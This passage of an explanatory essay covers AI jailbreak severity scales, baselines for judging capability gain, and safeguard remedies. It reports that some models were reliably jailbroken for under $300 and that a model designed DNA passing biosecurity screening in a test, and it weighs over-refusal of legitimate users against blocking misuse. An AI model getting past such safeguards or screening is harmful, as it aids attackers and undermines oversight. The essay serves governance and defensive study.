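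The lack of a documented case is only slightly reassuring. Such attempts are probably much rarer than online fraud, and a person with a downloaded model could do the written work without any developer noticing. The other cases are a poor guide to whether such an attempt would succeed, because a propagandist can publish thousands of bad posts and still benefit from one that spreads, while a single mistake can ruin a laboratory procedure.

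## Safeguard rules that take weaker models as the baseline

Developers can't tell how often users switch to weaker models after a refusal, but they still have to decide what their strongest models should refuse. Anthropic bases part of that decision on what weaker models can already do.

In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests.

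| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
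| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Looking for software flaws falls into two of the categories, depending on whether other models can find the same flaws. Anthropic reasons that if many models can find a flaw, defenders gain from letting Fable 5 find and fix it too, but that if only Fable 5 can find it, attackers could gain something new. Anthropic doesn't apply this comparison to the rest of the list, and it blocks ransomware and exploit writing even where a weaker model could do the same work.

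The rule is hard to apply because when someone asks a model to search a program, nobody yet knows whether it will find an easy flaw or an obscure one. A classifier can also check the answer, but applying the rule would still require knowing what other models would have found, which depends on how people use them. In Semgrep's tests, for example, Opus 4.6 identified the FreeBSD flaw only when it received the flawed function alone. Anthropic responds with a wide safety margin, which blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

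### The jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks at the same time. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, which Anthropic says include weaker AI models.
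2. **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if it is much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

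Capability gain matters more than the other axes. It gets the top score of 4 if the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse of the result would have severe consequences. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further assessment, even if it is public and anyone can use it.

The same output can therefore get different ratings at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in popular logging software. In two hypothetical cases, a jailbreak lets a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool can. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but the capability gain is zero because every scanner now detects it.

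Log4Shell is an easy case because the flaw is already well known. A harder case is a flaw that several models could find but nobody has found yet. An attacker who gets it from a jailbroken Fable 5 has something new, even if another model would have found it with enough searching. Whether assessors should count that as a gain depends on how much searching the other model would need.

Anthropic lowers the capability-gain score if a jailbroken model produces many false alarms, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the useful results. A fair comparison would lower the weaker models' scores for false alarms as well. In AISLE's test, cheap models could recognise the original flaw but often flagged the repaired code too, so they weren't a full alternative.

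#### The industry version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Both have four axes and a baseline that moves as other models improve, but the Forum's scores each axis from zero to three. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one without safeguards.

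A jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline might score zero for capability gain, because criminals can already buy that service. The Forum says a zero score doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on the framework.

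### What the safety frameworks say about other developers

The severity scales apply to individual jailbreaks. Developers also have company-wide frameworks for catastrophic risks, and under some of these, how much protection a company promises can depend on a rival's behaviour.

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It changed this commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to follow the recommendations in some situations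 where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

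Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 similarly argued that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It added that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company has since revised the framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a version 3.0.

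These clauses create different incentives. Anthropic's policy can lead it to do more when rivals are careful, but its basic plans don't depend on them. A single careless rival can lead OpenAI to do less under its policy, though it has to say so. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording was broader than OpenAI's because it could apply whenever other companies failed to adopt similar protocols, even if none had released a dangerous system.

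Anthropic's change was controversial. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of it, notes that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was still a massive change. The commenter has a point, because a promise that a company may later rewrite gives rivals less of an excuse for weak safeguards than one that depends on their behaviour from the start. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says an honest policy is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

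How these rules work in practice depends largely on who decides whether a rival's model has changed the situation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

### The argument for the comparison

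Blocking something that is freely available prevents little harm but still inconveniences legitimate users. The inconvenience can be large because malicious users are rare. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. If the true figure was 4% and one session in 100,000 was malicious, even a system that caught every malicious session would have interrupted about 4,000 harmless sessions for each malicious one.

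Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology at launch because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. By August, it had greatly reduced false positives but still described Fable 5 as unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Some of that work understandably looks alarming. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

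One weakness of the argument is that legitimate users can switch models too. If the weaker model is almost as good, a security engineer whose request is refused also loses little by using it, especially when the fallback is automatic. The main remaining drawbacks are the interruption and having to check more of the weaker model's work. These add up for someone scanning a large codebase but matter much less for someone with a single question.

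The argument also assumes that malicious users would go elsewhere. Some of the users described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports stayed with the service that had refused them. A block can therefore stop some people who have an alternative but don't use it, though it is unlikely to stop a determined expert.

### Objections to a moving baseline

#### Each release raises the baseline for the next

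Suppose a developer restricts a model only if it scores more than 10 points above the best widely available one. If each new model scores 5 points higher than the last and then becomes widely available, six releases raise the score by 30 points without triggering the rule. If the developer had kept comparing new models with the original one, it would have restricted them from the third release onwards.

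A company's own products can raise its baseline. When Anthropic checked which models could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, five of the eight models it tested were its own. In July 2026 it released Opus 5, which finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5, and it later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws. A baseline raised by Opus 5 could justify allowing this, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

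Two companies could also justify their releases by pointing to each other's models. Under a moving baseline, one careless company could lower the standard for all the others, because a powerful model with poor safeguards is in effect available to everyone. In tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI found that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up.

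Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that restricting a new model doesn't undo earlier releases. This reply is good for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but weak for closed models, whose developers can still withdraw them or add safeguards. Developers could therefore count only open-weight models in the baseline. The exploit demonstration would count as already available even under this stricter rule, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 reproduced it. Open-weight models typically trail frontier models by four to eight months, so the rule would keep safeguards in place for about that long.

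Another solution is to fix the baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy uses as its baseline what a team could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023, so a rival's release can't move a model back below the threshold. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, and could eventually require a developer to block things anyone can do with a downloaded model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

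It would be better to use both baselines. Comparing with 2023 shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world, which matters for public health and national security, while a comparison with today's open-weight models shows how much a particular block can still prevent.

#### Small gains can add up

Sinha and colleagues calculated that small differences in reliability add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task almost seven times as often as one that does so 90% of the time, so an assessor who looks at one answer at a time can miss a large gain.

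Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by giving a higher breadth score to jailbreaks that work on many tasks, since these are more likely to cover every step of an attack. But if assessors give each separate answer a zero for capability gain, they never score breadth. To avoid this, they would need to score the gain over the whole task.

#### Comparing single answers can miss combination

The ten-step example from earlier shows how this can go wrong. The weaker model gets the hard step right 5% of the time. A tester who gave it 50 attempts would probably see at least one right answer and might conclude that the frontier model's help with that step adds nothing. But if the frontier model answers the hard step, a user who relies on the weaker model for the other nine succeeds 37% of the time instead of 2%.

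Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing how reliably the models give the right answer, with the same number of attempts and no hints about which answer is right. They also need to know where the step fits into the larger task. The draft's provision for linked jailbreaks doesn't solve the problem, because it concerns several weaknesses in safeguards. Someone can combine a weaker model's output with ordinary answers from the frontier model without any jailbreak.

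#### Developers judge their own cases

A developer whose product has been jailbroken benefits from finding that other models could have done the same. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that AI companies listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak was minor, but describes the severity scale as a bid to write rules for the whole industry.

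Developers have access and expertise that outsiders lack, but in software, outsiders can repeat many of the comparisons if developers publish the instructions, the number of attempts and the false alarms. Anthropic's comparison after the Amazon report left out these details. Publishing them may be unsafe in biology, where a trusted outside body would have to repeat the tests privately.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The rating would depend on how dangerous the unlocked abilities are, whether people could already get them elsewhere, and whether the jailbreak works in long autonomous tasks or only in single answers. Officials have interests too, but unlike AI companies, they don't lose sales when a model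 goes offline.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* independently compares how well the safeguards of 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. It puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure how easily safeguards fail, but an assessor deciding what is "available elsewhere" also needs to know how much the model can do once they have failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was easy to jailbreak but built only 12 of 898 attacks in ExploitGym, even with its safeguards off.

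### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers can't make a model safe by working on the model alone, because safety depends on how people use it. A persuasive email to customers can have the same wording as one to the victims of a scam, so a model asked to write it can't distinguish the two uses. They concluded that most defences against misuse should lie outside the model, such as in email filters, and that assessments should focus on the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do.

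Their argument supports comparing models with a baseline. It fits propaganda and fraud well, but it fits exploit writing less well because the model may supply a rare skill. In ExploitBench's main test, only Mythos Preview completed any attacks. A model may not be able to tell who is asking, but refusing everyone except vetted users still withholds that skill until another model can supply it.

FAR.AI starts from a similar premise, arguing in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole system depends heavily on the weakest frontier models people can access. But it reaches a different conclusion, proposing a minimum standard for every developer made up of safeguards that competitors already use. This could stop a careless company from lowering the baseline, but it would do little about open-weight models.

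### What each remedy can reach

A remedy is useful against substitution or combination only if it affects the model that the refused user turns to.

| Remedy | Developer's own older models | Other companies' closed models | Open-weight models run at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching safeguards on older models | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring across requests | Yes | No | No |
| Sharing information between developers | Yes | Yes | No |
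| Controls outside AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer can put its newest safeguards on its older models without anyone else's agreement. But if Opus 4.8 had exactly the same filter as Fable 5, it would also block the legitimate requests that Fable 5 wrongly blocks. A broad filter on Fable 5 is tolerable because those users can still get a decent answer from Opus 4.8. A more sensible approach is to match the safeguards only for the hard steps where the older model is also dangerous.

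Monitoring is meant to detect harmful projects made up of harmless-looking requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic that arrives through other companies' services. It says that it won't train models on this data, that it logs every time an employee looks at the data, and that it then deletes the data in almost all cases. Customers with confidential data still have to accept that Anthropic holds copies.

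Thirty days is long enough to reveal many cyberattacks but may be too short for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' biology trial lasted eight weeks, nearly twice as long. Monitoring also can't show Anthropic what the user did with another model, although the requests sent to Anthropic may reveal what the project is.

Developers can supply some of the missing information by sharing what they find. OpenAI's tip about a Kenyan influence operation helped Anthropic find related accounts on its own service. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publication. But sharing may expose innocent customers' data, and if one company wrongly suspects someone, that person could lose access to several services.

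Vetted access reduces the burden of strict safeguards but doesn't stop anyone from using a weaker model. Small laboratories and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. Vetted access also makes approved accounts worth stealing, and the criminals who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model already had stolen credentials from an AI vendor.

Testing a new model together with open-weight models doesn't block anyone, but it can show a developer where to put safeguards. If the new model greatly improves the best open-weight model's results by helping with one step, the developer can block that step and allow other requests in the field, which would produce fewer false positives than a broad filter. The tests should include the software that people use with the models. The consultancy Booz Allen warns in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model in isolation understates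 the risk, because the risk also depends on the model's tools and autonomy.

Controls outside AI are the only ones in the table that apply to someone running an open-weight model at home. For example, many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whichever model the customer used. It doesn't cover chemical weapons, and it misses people who buy from a company that doesn't screen or who make the DNA themselves. It also takes companies time and delays some legitimate research.

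Better models may make DNA screening harder. In Anthropic's automated test, Opus 5 designed DNA that passed the screening checks for seven of ten pathogens, although the test couldn't show that the designs would work. Screening companies therefore have to keep improving their checks as ordinary models improve, even if frontier models' safeguards work.
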